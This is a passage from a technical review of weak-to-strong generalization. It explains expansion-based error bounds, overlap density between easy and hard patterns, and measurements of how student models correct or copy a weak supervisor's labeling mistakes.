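| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The tighter bound gives a negative error rate in the impossible case, and less than half of the simplified figure in the possible case with strong expansion.

The last row shows that a student can beat its labels even when expansion is weak, but it has to fit them very closely. For a fully robust student, the simplified bound is lower than the labels' error whenever d is below 1.5ca. Since d must also exceed ca, the theorem guarantees correction when the disagreement d is between ca and 1.5ca. That range is 18 to 27 percent when c = 0.9 and 6 to 9 percent when c = 0.3. Below the range no such student exists, and above it the student may have added too many mistakes of its own.

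In one later application, the theorem's upper bound was nearly twice the actual error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) trained a model to outline densely packed cell nuclei in brain images, using automatically generated labels. The model's error was 0.17, lower than that of the labels and below the bound of 0.32. The paper calls the two figures reasonably close. The result is consistent with the theorem, but a bound this loose is of limited use for predicting how well a particular student will do.

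### Students that can copy their teacher

The student with word counts could copy the weak labeling rule exactly, so the theory should exclude it. The published version of *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* adds a short proposition showing that if any student of a given type can match the weak labels perfectly on the covered examples, the expansion condition of Theorem 4.1 fails for that type.

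The reason is that a perfect copy gives a correctly labeled review a different label from any mislabeled neighbor, so it is not robust at either one. If we remove all such reviews, the remaining correctly labeled ones have no mislabeled neighbors, so they cannot expand.

The proposition needs a qualification for the case where nearly every correctly labeled review has a mislabeled neighbor. The copy is then robust on almost no examples, and the set that remains may be smaller than the cutoff q, in which case it doesn't have to expand. Theorem 4.1 still gives no guarantee for the copy, because a student that is robust on so few examples violates the condition on disagreement and robustness.

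Under the proposition, making a student stronger by making it more flexible has two opposite effects on the bound. A more flexible type of student includes more possible classifiers, so it is more likely to include one that copies the teacher, which lowers c. But it can also fit the correct labels more closely, which lowers d. Lang and colleagues see it as an advantage that the bound can move either way, since in the 2021 benchmark of weak supervision a more flexible end model was better on some tasks and worse on others.

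The word counts and the embeddings differ in this way. An embedding has no separate entry for the word "incredible", and two paraphrases tend to have similar embeddings even if only one of them contains it. The pretrained representation improves the student partly by making the rule harder to copy.

This fits the earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues that RoBERTa moves toward the weak labels if it is trained for long enough. A large network can probably fit almost any labels eventually. If the type of student includes everything such a network could learn, the proposition applies and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem can give a guarantee only if the type is limited to classifiers that training is likely to produce, such as those it reaches before it stops.

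The theorem does not explain why training would produce a robust classifier. Lang and colleagues cite work on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, in which students failed to match their teachers exactly even when they had the capacity to. Optimization difficulties may be one cause. The theorem assumes robustness and expansion instead of modeling whatever prevents the student from copying its teacher, whether that is the representation or some feature of the training process.

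### How a student learns about unlabeled examples

Theorem 4.2 bounds the error on uncovered examples. Its argument uses two kinds of neighbors.

If a robust student is wrong about some uncovered negative reviews, it must also be wrong about their correctly labeled neighbors among the covered reviews, so it disagrees with those labels. Where it is right about uncovered reviews, it must also be right about their mislabeled neighbors, so it disagrees with those labels too. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, mistakes lead to more disagreement than successes do. A student that fits the weak labels well therefore cannot be making many mistakes on uncovered reviews.

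The algebra is short. Let m be the share of uncovered examples on which a fully robust student is wrong, and suppose that both kinds of connection expand with the same c. Then

d ≥ c(1 − a)m + ca(1 − m).

The first term is the disagreement that the student's mistakes cause, and the second is the disagreement that its successes cause. Solving for m gives

m ≤ (d − ca) / (c(1 − 2a)).

The full theorem allows for small sets that don't expand and for a share t of uncovered examples on which the student is not robust:

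true error ≤ max(q, (d − ca)/(c(1 − 2a))) + t × (1 + a/(1 − 2a)).

Two expansion conditions apply here. Sets of uncovered examples on which a possible student is robust and wrong must expand to the correctly labeled examples, and sets of uncovered examples on which it is robust and right must expand to the mislabeled ones. The student must also fit the labels well enough, and be robust enough on the uncovered examples, to keep d + t below c(1 − q − a).

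Suppose a = 0.2 and q = 0.05, and a fully robust student disagrees with 20 percent of its labels. If c = 0.9, the fraction is 0.02/0.54, or about 0.04. The cutoff is larger, so the error bound is 0.05. The student is therefore guaranteed to be right on at least 95 percent of the class's uncovered examples, although it saw no labels for them. If c = 0.3, the bound is 0.14/0.18, or about 0.78, which is too high to be useful. With 10 percent disagreement at the same c, it would fall to 0.22.

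The values of c in the two theorems are not interchangeable because they describe connections between different pairs of sets. For example, uncovered reviews could have many correctly labeled neighbors even if mislabeled reviews had few. Lang and colleagues also prove a version of Theorem 4.2 in which the connections to correct and wrong labels expand at different rates, and they use it in their experiments.

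Theorem 4.2 depends a good deal on the mislabeled neighbors. Another version uses only the connection to correctly labeled examples, and for a fully robust student it replaces the fraction with d/(c(1 − a)). In the example with c = 0.9, that gives 0.28 instead of 0.04. This weaker version counts all 20 points of disagreement as possible mistakes, while Theorem 4.2 discounts 18 of them because even a perfect student would disagree with that many labels.

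Coverage does not appear in either formula, but it has an indirect effect through a and c. When more examples are covered, each uncovered one is more likely to have a labeled neighbor, which tends to raise c. But a rule that labels more examples may make more errors, which raises a. Lang and colleagues say that in practice there is no consistent relationship between coverage and performance, and the theorems don't impose one.

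The same tradeoff arises when researchers discard a small model's less confident labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses both theorems to analyze this practice. Stricter filtering lowers the error rate of the remaining labels, but it also shrinks the covered set. The covered and uncovered sets can then differ so much that the student no longer generalizes from one to the other. In the terms of Theorem 4.2, the discarded examples may have few neighbors left among the labeled ones.

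### Students that are robust on average

So far, a student has counted as non-robust at an example if it labels even one neighbor differently. Under this very strict standard, known as adversarial robustness, an adversary who could choose any neighbor would still fail to change the student's answer. Ordinary training does not produce this robustness. Some developers use adversarial training to get closer, but most work on weak supervision finds gains without it.

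Lang and colleagues therefore extend both theorems to students that usually give neighbors the same label. They call a student η-robust at an example if it labels at most a fraction η of the example's neighbors differently from the example itself. The strict standard is the case η = 0.

The student is η-robust on most examples if its average rate of disagreement between neighbors is small relative to η. Suppose it gives a random example and a random neighbor of that example different labels with probability γ. Then it can fail to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of the examples. If γ is 0.005, or one pair in 200, and η is 0.05, that fraction is at most 10 percent.

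The data must meet a stricter condition in return. Ordinary expansion can depend on a small share of the links between neighbors. Suppose that 600 correctly labeled reviews have neighbors among 140 of the 200 mislabeled ones, which is enough for c = 0.9, but that ten of those 140 have 300 correctly labeled neighbors each and the other 130 have only one each. The ten account for 3,000 of the 3,130 links. A student could get the other 130 reviews wrong while treating neighbors differently in only 4 percent of the links.

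Robust expansion excludes this situation. It counts only the smallest set of neighbors that accounts for at least 1 − η of the links, with each link weighted by how common its two examples are. If all the reviews are equally common and η is 0.05, the ten well-connected reviews are enough. The neighborhood then makes up 5 percent of the mislabeled reviews instead of 70 percent, and c would have to be below 0.07.

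The formulas in both theorems stay the same when robust expansion replaces ordinary expansion, but the non-robust examples are now those at which the student is not η-robust. In the case with a = 0.2, c = 0.9 and 20 percent disagreement, a non-robust share of 10 percent raises the bound in Theorem 4.1 from 0.13 to just under 0.20. This removes almost all of the guaranteed gain, although the tighter bound is still 0.11. So the relaxed theorem applies to ordinary students in principle, but the simplified formula guarantees little unless the student is very consistent.

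### Co-training and self-training

Expansion originated outside research on weak supervision. Related ideas come from two older methods in which models learn from labels that they or other models produced.

Blum and Mitchell introduced co-training in 1998 for examples that have two separate descriptions, or views. A classifier that uses one view labels examples for a classifier that uses the other. The X-ray task from the Snorkel project has this form, since the rules used radiologists' reports and the end model used only the images.

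Blum and Mitchell assumed that the views are independent once the true class is known. For the X-rays, this would mean that among abnormal scans, the wording of the report gives no further information about the image. The rules' errors would then look random to the end model, even though each error follows from the text of a report. If the end model has a true error of e, it disagrees with a label either when it is wrong and the label is right or when it is right and the label is wrong. With two classes,

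d = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)a,

so e = (d − a)/(1 − 2a).

If 20 percent of labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 26 percent of all labels, the student's true error is 0.06/0.6, or 10 percent. The same formula applies to examples on which the rules abstained.

Lang and colleagues show that this is a special case of their theory. If the neighbors of an X-ray case are defined as all cases with the same image, whatever their reports contain, the end model gives these cases the same prediction, so it is robust everywhere. Independence makes the expansion perfect, with c = 1 and q = 0. Theorem 4.2 and the tighter form of Theorem 4.1 then reduce to the co-training formula.

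In practice, the views are rarely independent. A faint abnormality is hard to see in an image and may also lead a radiologist to write a vague report. When a keyword rule supervises a language model, there are no separate views, because the rule and the model use the same text. The expansion theorems allow for such dependence by letting c fall below 1.

The co-training formula also shows how much one can learn from the disagreement between student and teacher. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) makes this connection. In its own theory, the amount of disagreement determines how much the student gains, so more disagreement is a good sign, but in Theorem 4.1, disagreement beyond the necessary minimum weakens the guarantee. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Disagreement can consist of corrections or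 new mistakes, and telling which requires an assumption about the student or the data.

In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions on unlabeled data. A 2020 analysis of self-training by Wei, Shen and colleagues also uses expansion and can explain pseudolabel correction, but it assumes that every example has a pseudolabel. To apply it to rules, Lang and colleagues had to count each abstention as an error, and the result then requires the rules to cover at least two thirds of the examples. The rule based on "incredible" and "horrible" covers only 6 percent.

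The two theories also use expansion in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues start from the mislabeled examples on which the student repeats the error. If these have enough correctly labeled neighbors, a robust student must be wrong about those neighbors too, and would then disagree with more labels than their theorem allows. The argument requires c above a/(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a = 0.2. Theorem 4.1 starts from the correctly labeled examples on which the student is right and works for any c above zero, although a small c gives a weak bound. On positive film reviews, the measured expansion was too low for Wei and colleagues' self-training result to apply.

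### Rules and small models as teachers

The theorems apply to both keyword rules and small language models, since they depend only on the teacher's errors and their neighbors. If a small model labels every example, no examples are uncovered, and only Theorem 4.1 is relevant. The match with OpenAI's language experiments is not exact, because the theorems assume a single label for each example, while the small models in those experiments supplied probabilities.

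A more important difference is where expansion comes from. Within one class, a correctly labeled example and a mislabeled one have different pseudolabels, so if they are neighbors, the teacher has labeled similar examples differently. If a teacher always labels neighbors alike, there is no expansion between its correct and wrong labels, and Theorem 4.1 cannot guarantee that the student will correct any of the teacher's errors.

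Keyword rules can label paraphrases of the same review differently, so paraphrases supply plenty of expansion. For example, changing "incredible" to "horrible" reverses the rule's label but barely changes the review's meaning. A small language model uses the whole text and is probably more consistent. If it mislabels a sarcastic review, it may also mislabel every paraphrase of it. Paraphrases would then connect few of its wrong labels to correct ones, and expansion would have to come from another kind of neighbor, such as a review with similar content but a plainer tone. A strong student might treat those two reviews alike, but that requires more than treating paraphrases alike.

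The same reasoning applies to human supervisors. When a person makes a careless error on one version of a question but answers another version correctly, the wrong label has a correct one nearby. A person with a mistaken belief gives the same wrong answer to every version, so the theory offers a guarantee only if the student connects the question to others that the person answers correctly.

The theorems are about assigning examples to a fixed set of classes, so they do not cover reward modeling, where OpenAI's results were weakest. Lang and colleagues name reward modeling as a direction for future work.

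Expansion is one of several explanations for weak-to-strong generalization. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* lists others, including one in which the weak model passes on a hidden concept that the strong model already represents and one based on linear models with more parameters than training examples. Some of these explanations are compatible. For instance, Shin and colleagues argue that examples containing both easy and hard patterns give rise to expansion.

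To calculate either bound, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, which examples belong to which class and how the resulting sets connect. This requires true labels or a good substitute. Researchers can get these for film reviews and compare the bounds with how students actually perform.

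## Measuring when the student gains, in both settings

The expansion theorems would be more useful if researchers could measure expansion in real data and use it to predict whether a student will outperform its labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tries this on film reviews labeled by a single rule. Shin and colleagues test a simpler property, overlap density, on their nine rule-labeled datasets and 19 language datasets.

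### Generating neighbors for film reviews

The film reviews come from the IMDb collection, which has 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The rule based on "incredible" and "horrible" labels about 1,500 of the training reviews. Lang and colleagues trained five students with SentenceBERT embeddings, each on a random 80 percent of those labeled reviews, and used the remaining 20 percent to decide when to stop. They used no true labels in training, because they based the stopping decision on the rule's labels and did not tune the training settings.

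To measure expansion, they needed to know which reviews are neighbors, meaning paraphrases of each other. Even 25,000 reviews are unlikely to include two that make the same points in different words. Counting neighbors within the collection would therefore show no expansion, however well connected the reviews that people could write might be. Lang and colleagues generated neighbors instead, in three steps:

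1. A paraphrasing model rewrites a review without using either keyword. The rule abstains on the new version, which makes it an uncovered neighbor.
2. GPT-4 paraphrases one sentence of the new version and works in the keyword opposite to the original one. The rule now gives the opposite label, so a mislabeled review acquires a correctly labeled neighbor.
3. A classifier trained on true labels checks each version, and the researchers discard any in which the verdict on the film seems to have changed.

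They then took the set of correctly labeled reviews that a student also classifies correctly, and calculated

estimated expansion = (share of mislabeled reviews whose generated neighbor is in the set) / (share of correctly labeled reviews in the set).

Suppose a student is right about 90 percent of the correctly labeled reviews, and 72 percent of the mislabeled reviews have their generated neighbor in that 90 percent. The estimate is then 0.72/0.9 = 0.8.

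This can only be a rough estimate. Theorem 4.1 uses the lowest expansion over every set that a possible student could produce, and finding that set is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues used the lowest value from their five students. A student they didn't train could have a lower one, which tends to make the estimate too high. The calculation also uses only one generated neighbor per mislabeled review and ignores any others in the set, which makes the estimate too low. The samples are also small, since the coverage and error rates imply that each half of the collection contains only about 100 negative and 160 positive reviews that the rule mislabels.

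### Results on covered reviews

The table shows the results for reviews that the rule labeled. Its figures for disagreement and the student's error are each the highest that Lang and colleagues report from the five runs.

| Covered reviews | Expansion | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with the rule | Error bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
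| Positive | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The bounds come from the tighter form of Theorem 4.1. For negative reviews, the bound is less than half of the rule's error, so the theory predicts that the student will correct some of the labels, which it did. For positive reviews, the bound is higher than the rule's error, so the theorem does not guarantee any correction, and the worst student was less accurate than the rule. At that level of expansion, a gain is guaranteed only if the student disagrees with less than about 26 percent of the labels, and this student disagreed with 29 percent.

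Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish cases where correction occurs from cases where it doesn't. Two classes are not much evidence for that, particularly since they differ in the rule's error rate as well as in expansion. A bound above the rule's error also leaves open whether correction will occur, and on positive reviews the five students were in fact two points more accurate than the rule on average.

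The figures for negative reviews are not entirely consistent either. In another table, the students' average accuracy on these reviews is 95.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If both tables describe the same runs on the same reviews, the worst error must have been slightly above 0.05, marginally higher than the bound. That would still be about half of the rule's error.

A small excess over the published bounds would not refute the theorem, because they leave out the term for reviews on which the student is not robust. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the student gives every paraphrase of a review the same label. If the student failed to do so for 10 percent of the reviews, the bound would rise from 0.37 to 0.44 for positive reviews and from 0.05 to 0.07 for negative ones, and the prediction for negative reviews would still hold.

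### Results on uncovered reviews

For uncovered reviews, Lang and colleagues used the version of Theorem 4.2 that has separate expansion values for correct and wrong labels.

| Uncovered reviews | Expansion to correct labels | Expansion to wrong labels | Error bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are below 0.5, so they guarantee that the student does better than random guessing in each class. They also rule out getting every uncovered positive review wrong, as the student that used word counts did.

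The bounds are less good at showing where the student will do best. The negative class has the higher bound, but the student made far fewer mistakes on it. The formula shows why. Let d be the student's disagreement with its labels, a the rule's error, and c₁ and c₂ the expansion to correct and wrong labels. For a fully robust student,

error ≤ (d − c₂a) / (c₁(1 − a) − c₂a).

For negative reviews, the rounded figures give 0.012/0.035, or about 0.35, which is close to the published 0.37. Both numbers are so small that a slight change in either one moves the bound a lot. If the student disagreed with 13 percent of the labels instead of 12, the bound would rise to 0.64. For positive reviews, the same one-point change would raise it by only about 0.03. A bound this sensitive can support the theory after the fact but would be unreliable for prediction.

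The measurement couldn't be used as a forecast without true labels anyway, because Lang and colleagues needed them to separate correctly labeled reviews from incorrectly labeled ones and to check the paraphrases. They say they took the measurement to test their assumptions. Overlap density is a more practical candidate, since researchers can estimate it from the supervisor's confidence and the similarity between examples.

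### Easy and hard patterns

Overlap density builds on Shin and colleagues' distinction between easy patterns, which the supervisor can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. For a keyword rule, the word "boring" is an easy pattern, and a remark about checking one's watch is a hard one. This gives three main kinds of example:

- **Easy-only:** "The plot was boring."
- **Hard-only:** "I checked my watch before the first murder."
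- **Overlap:** "It was so boring that I checked my watch before the first murder."

The rule labels the overlap review correctly because of "boring". A student trained on enough reviews like it can learn to associate watch-checking with a negative verdict, and then classify the hard-only review. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, 2025) calls overlap examples a bridge between the two kinds of pattern. Overlap density is the share of the data that these examples make up.

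The other two kinds of review do not help the student learn the hard pattern. Easy-only reviews do not contain it, and hard-only reviews have unreliable labels because the supervisor can only guess. Shin and colleagues therefore argue that the amount of data available for learning hard patterns is the number of overlap examples, regardless of the dataset's total size.

They tested this on artificial data in which they controlled which patterns each example contained. The supervisor and student were both logistic regression models, but the supervisor received zeros in place of the hard features. As they added overlap examples to the student's training data, most of the student's gain came on hard-only examples, where the supervisor was no better than chance. On easy-only examples, the student began below the supervisor and gradually caught up. Adding easy-only or hard-only examples instead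 produced no such gain.

This is the cleanest evidence for the mechanism because the researchers knew exactly what they were adding. But they built the data to fit their assumptions, so the experiment shows that overlap can produce a gain, not how often it does in real data.

### What the overlap theorem says

Shin and colleagues connect overlap to expansion through a theorem of their own, which is also numbered 4.1. It concerns the student's error on hard-only examples of one class. Let

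- e be the supervisor's error rate on those examples,
- h be the share of them on which the student disagrees with the supervisor,
- o be the share of correctly labeled overlap examples on which the student disagrees with the supervisor,
- n be the share of correctly labeled overlap examples on which the student is not robust, and
- c be the expansion from correctly labeled overlap examples to mislabeled hard-only ones.

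Then, for a student that fits the labels on overlap examples well enough,

error on hard-only examples ≤ h + e − 2ce(1 − o − n).

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40 percent of hard-only examples, and a fully robust student disagrees with it on 40 percent of hard-only and 5 percent of overlap examples. With c = 0.9, the bound is 0.8 − 0.684, or about 0.12, so the student has corrected most of the supervisor's errors. With c = 0.3, the bound is 0.57, which is above the supervisor's own error rate and so doesn't guarantee any improvement.

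The argument is the one Lang and colleagues make, with overlap examples as the correctly labeled neighbors of mislabeled hard-only ones.

Overlap density does not appear in the formula. The expansion value c compares a share of one group with a share of another, so it could be the same whether overlap examples make up 5 percent of the data or 50 percent. More overlap examples might raise c or help the student learn, but the theorem doesn't show that they will. The support for that claim comes from the informal argument about the amount of usable data and from the experiments.

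*The Overlap Paradigm*, a course project that turns the method into a software toolkit, describes the theorem as proof that overlap density limits the student's performance, and infers that the relationship is linear. This overstates the theorem, which is about how well the student matches the labels on overlap examples, however many there are.

### Detecting overlap

Real examples do not come with their easy and hard features marked, so Shin and colleagues use a two-step algorithm to estimate which examples contain both.

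1. **Find the hard-only examples.** The algorithm sorts examples by the supervisor's confidence and looks for a point where the pattern of scores changes. It treats everything below that point as hard-only, on the grounds that a supervisor with no usable pattern will be unsure.
2. **Find the overlap examples among the rest.** For each remaining example, the algorithm finds the hard-only example most similar to it. A high similarity suggests that the example also contains a hard pattern, so the algorithm counts it as overlap. It counts the others as easy-only. A change in the sorted scores again sets the threshold.

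The researchers measured similarity as the absolute value of cosine similarity, which they chose after trying several alternatives. For neural networks, they compared activations in the last layer, which gave clearer results than the raw inputs.

Neither step uses true labels, but either can go wrong. A supervisor can give a wrong label with high confidence, as when a keyword rule labels "never boring" negative. It can also have low confidence on an example that contains no useful pattern, easy or hard, and the algorithm will then count that example as hard-only.

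Shin and colleagues deliberately added such mistakes to the artificial data. Mistaking hard-only examples for overlap did the most damage, because it added badly labeled examples to the training set. Mistaking easy-only examples for overlap did little harm until such examples made up about 30 percent of the selection. Beyond that, the student relied too heavily on the easy pattern.

### The same experiment in both settings

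Shin and colleagues applied this algorithm in both settings, with Qwen1.5 supervising Llama 3 in one and Snorkel's label model supervising a four-layer neural network in the other. They trained only a linear classifier on Llama's activations, so this student is similar in form to the one Lang and colleagues used.

For each dataset, they split the pseudolabeled examples into overlap and non-overlap groups. They then built training sets with overlap shares from 0 to 100 percent and trained a student on each. The table gives group sizes for some of the datasets, averaged over 20 repetitions. The shares are calculated from the published counts.

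| Dataset | Supervisor | Pseudolabeled examples | Overlap | Hard-only | Easy-only | Size of controlled training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | Small model | 5,000 | 77% | 8% | 15% | 1,150 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | Small model | 5,000 | 31% | 59% | 10% | 1,545 |
| PAWS (recognizing paraphrases) | Small model | 5,000 | 13% | 51% | 36% | 663 |
| Tennis (video frames) | Rules | 3,480 | 78% | 2% | 20% | 754 |
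| IMDb (film reviews) | Rules | 10,000 | 45% | 49% | 6% | 2,469 |
| SMS (text-message spam) | Rules | 2,286 | 29% | 66% | 5% | 662 |
| CDR (chemicals and diseases) | Rules | 4,215 | 26% | 69% | 5% | 1,108 |

In the language datasets, the student's improvement over its supervisor generally increased with the overlap share. In many of the rule-labeled datasets, the four-layer network overtook the label model as the share rose. Shin and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and give no numbers for individual datasets, so readers can't calculate a reliable PGR for each.

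They divide the results into three regimes and show an example of each in both settings:

- **Low overlap:** There are too few overlap examples, or the algorithm detects them too poorly, and the student does worse than its supervisor.
- **Medium overlap:** The student matches its supervisor or does slightly better.
- **High overlap:** The student approaches the accuracy it would reach with true labels.

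In both settings, the student gained nothing on some datasets. The regimes are a convenient description of these outcomes, but they are hard to test because each definition combines the amount of overlap with the quality of detection. If the student failed on a dataset with high estimated overlap, one could always blame poor detection.

Detection was unreliable on some of the rule-labeled datasets. For the film reviews, the number of overlap examples averaged 4,485, with a standard deviation of 2,621 across repetitions. In the language datasets, the standard deviation was never more than about a tenth of the average. The difference may come from the label model. Five rules can produce only a limited number of vote combinations, so many reviews share the same confidence score, and a small shift in the threshold can move thousands between groups.

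Shin and colleagues also used overlap to decide where to collect data. They divided each language dataset into two sources, one with 90 percent overlap and one with 10 percent, and let an algorithm choose between them over 25 rounds. In each round, it sampled from the source with the higher estimated overlap, after adding a bonus for sources it had sampled less. This produced better students than choosing sources at random on Amazon Polarity and on DREAM, a test of dialogue comprehension. The researchers don't always expect such a result, since it requires enough overlap examples and a reliable way to find them.

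### Other explanations for the curves

Shin and colleagues say on their conference poster that the extent of overlap predicts weak-to-strong generalization. The curves rise in both settings, but similar curves can have different causes, and the overlap share is not the only thing that changes along them.

Label accuracy probably changes too. The detection algorithm puts the examples on which the supervisor is least confident in the non-overlap group, and for CDR, about 94 percent of that group is hard-only. A training set with no overlap therefore consists almost entirely of low-confidence examples, while one with full overlap consists entirely of higher-confidence ones. If labels were correct for 60 percent of the low-confidence examples and 90 percent of the higher-confidence ones, moving from no overlap to full overlap would raise label accuracy from about 62 to 90 percent. Almost any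 student would benefit from that, even if no example contained both easy and hard patterns.

This explanation works less well for Tennis, where hard-only examples make up only about a tenth of the non-overlap group. The comparison is therefore mostly between overlap and easy-only examples, which is closer to the comparison the theory requires. However, detection on Tennis was among the least stable of the datasets, with an easy-only group that averaged 680 examples and had a standard deviation of 706.

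Label accuracy alone probably doesn't determine whether the student gains. In the filtering experiments of *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, stricter filters left more accurate labels, but the student improved only up to a point and then got worse. By then, the filter had removed many of the hardest questions and reduced the variety of the rest. The decline fits the idea that the student needs examples with hard patterns as well as correct labels, although losing variety could also hurt the student for other reasons.

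Training set size is another complication. Shin and colleagues warn that when overlap examples are scarce, a training set with a high share of them has to be small. The appendix lists one size for each dataset, roughly that of the smaller of its two groups, so the number of examples probably stays constant along each curve. But the size differs a lot between datasets. The controlled training sets for PAWS had 663 examples, although 5,000 pseudolabeled examples were available.

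The size of the training set can by itself determine whether a student outperforms the weak model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports results for the same kind of student trained on 75, 2,000 and 20,000 weakly labeled examples. With 75, the student fit its training labels perfectly but was only about as accurate as the weak model on new examples. With 2,000 it was more accurate than the weak model, and with 20,000 it was almost perfect. A student's failure to gain on a dataset with little overlap could therefore be due to too little training data overall rather than to the lack of overlap.

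The estimated share of overlap also doesn't reliably separate datasets where the student gains from those where it doesn't. SMS and CDR have similar shares, 29 and 26 percent, but in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, RoBERTa trained on MeTaL's labels recovered nearly the whole gap on SMS and scored ten points below the label model on CDR. The comparison is rough because Shin and colleagues used a different student and label model. But they argue that overlap is a property of the data that carries over between models, so it should have some bearing on RoBERTa's results.

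### Whether the small network had pretrained knowledge

How closely the two settings match depends partly on what the four-layer network received as input. Llama was pretrained on an enormous amount of text before it saw any weak labels. If the network's inputs did not come from a pretrained model, similar curves would suggest that pretraining matters less than other experiments indicate.

Shin and colleagues do not specify the input to their network. In experiments on the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave small networks features from a pretrained BERT model for text and from a pretrained image classifier for the video datasets. If Shin and colleagues used the same features, their network had pretrained knowledge on seven of the nine datasets, even though the network itself was trained from scratch. The likely exceptions are Census, which predicts income from tabular data, and Spambase,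 which describes emails by features such as word frequencies. Those two datasets would be the most informative about students without pretraining, but they are too few to settle the question.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on neural networks. They replaced the four-layer network with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and used the raw inputs to detect overlap. The curves were noisier, but the student still improved as overlap increased. The trend was similar when the network selected the overlap examples and XGBoost learned from them. This supports their view that overlap is a property of the data, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because more accurate labels would help XGBoost too.

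### Later work

In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) explain the student's gain more by the pair of models than by the examples. They analyze a simplified regression problem and attribute the gain to lower variance, which depends on how the two models' features differ. Shin and colleagues changed the data but kept the same pair of models within each setting, so their curves cannot show how much such differences matter. An experiment that used several supervisors and students on the same training examples could show this.

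No independent group appears to have repeated the two-setting experiment. *The Overlap Paradigm* makes the algorithms easier to use, but its figures come from the original paper. A replication could test the mechanism more directly by comparing overlap examples with easy-only examples whose labels are equally accurate. This comparison would require true labels for the training examples, which researchers have for these datasets.

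## Which of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies

A student that outperforms its supervisor has corrected some of the supervisor's mistakes, but it has usually copied others and added a few of its own. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of each there are. Two students trained on labels that are 70 percent correct could both reach 78 percent accuracy, with one repeating twice as many of the wrong labels as the other. This matters for the comparison with human supervision, where the main worry is that a model will learn to repeat people's errors.

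### Counting copied mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by agreement, the share of test examples on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. With two classes, agreement and the two error rates are enough to work out how many mistakes the student copied. Let a be the supervisor's error rate, e the student's error rate and d the share of examples on which they disagree. The student either copies or corrects each of the supervisor's mistakes, and it may add new ones, so

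a = copied + corrected,

e = copied + new,

d = corrected + new.

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives

copied = (a + e − d) / 2.

If the supervisor is wrong on 30 percent of examples, the student is wrong on 22 percent, and the two disagree on 20 percent, then the student has copied the supervisor's errors on 16 percent of examples, corrected them on 14 percent, and made new errors on 6 percent.

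The same calculation works for the film reviews labeled by the rule based on "incredible" and "horrible", using the error and disagreement rates that Lang and colleagues published:

| Covered reviews | Rule's mistakes | Copied | Corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Positive | 33% | 19.5% | 13.5% | 15.5% |

The student copied about one in seven of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and about three in five on positive ones. On positive reviews, it corrected many of the rule's mistakes but made even more new ones. These figures are rough because each published rate is the highest of five training runs, and the rates may not all come from the same run.

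Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that students given plain training on weak labels consistently had high agreement with their supervisors, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Those students must have copied some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 percent of examples and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, at least 10 points of that agreement must be on wrong answers. The pattern appeared on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling, and with models of every size.

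Burns and colleagues also found that, on examples where the supervisor was wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller students did, although the larger students had more capacity to fit the wrong labels. They call this surprising, and suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

### Drifting toward the labels

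How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes also depends on how long it trains. In both settings, the student's predictions tend to get closer to the true labels first and move toward the weak labels later.

When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a fully pretrained RoBERTa on labels produced by rules, its early predictions matched the true labels more often than they matched the rules' labels. At that stage, RoBERTa must have corrected more of the rules' mistakes than it copied, because a student's accuracy can't otherwise exceed its agreement with its supervisor.

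When the supervisors are small models, the drift depends on the difference in size between supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training when the two were close in size. When they were far apart, it often rose at first, then started to fall well before the student had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language tasks, but finding that point requires true labels.

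The student's accuracy on new examples fell before it had seen any training example twice, so it must have learned something general about where the supervisor goes wrong. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model memorizes particular training examples.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same drift in much smaller models when they were trained for more epochs, or passes through the data. The task was to pick the more harmless of two answers. The smallest model in each of two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, labeled about 4,000 examples to train the larger models in its family. With more epochs, the larger models' accuracy moved toward the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ended up below the smallest model's 90.95 percent.

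Yao and colleagues found that the students copied their supervisor's calibration as well as its mistakes. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The smallest Pythia model was the least accurate of its family but the best calibrated. Prolonged training on its labels made the larger models less accurate and better calibrated.

### How pretraining helps a student resist wrong labels

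The versions of RoBERTa with much less pretraining lacked that good early phase. Zhu and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a model favor general patterns of language over the superficial ones that rules rely on.

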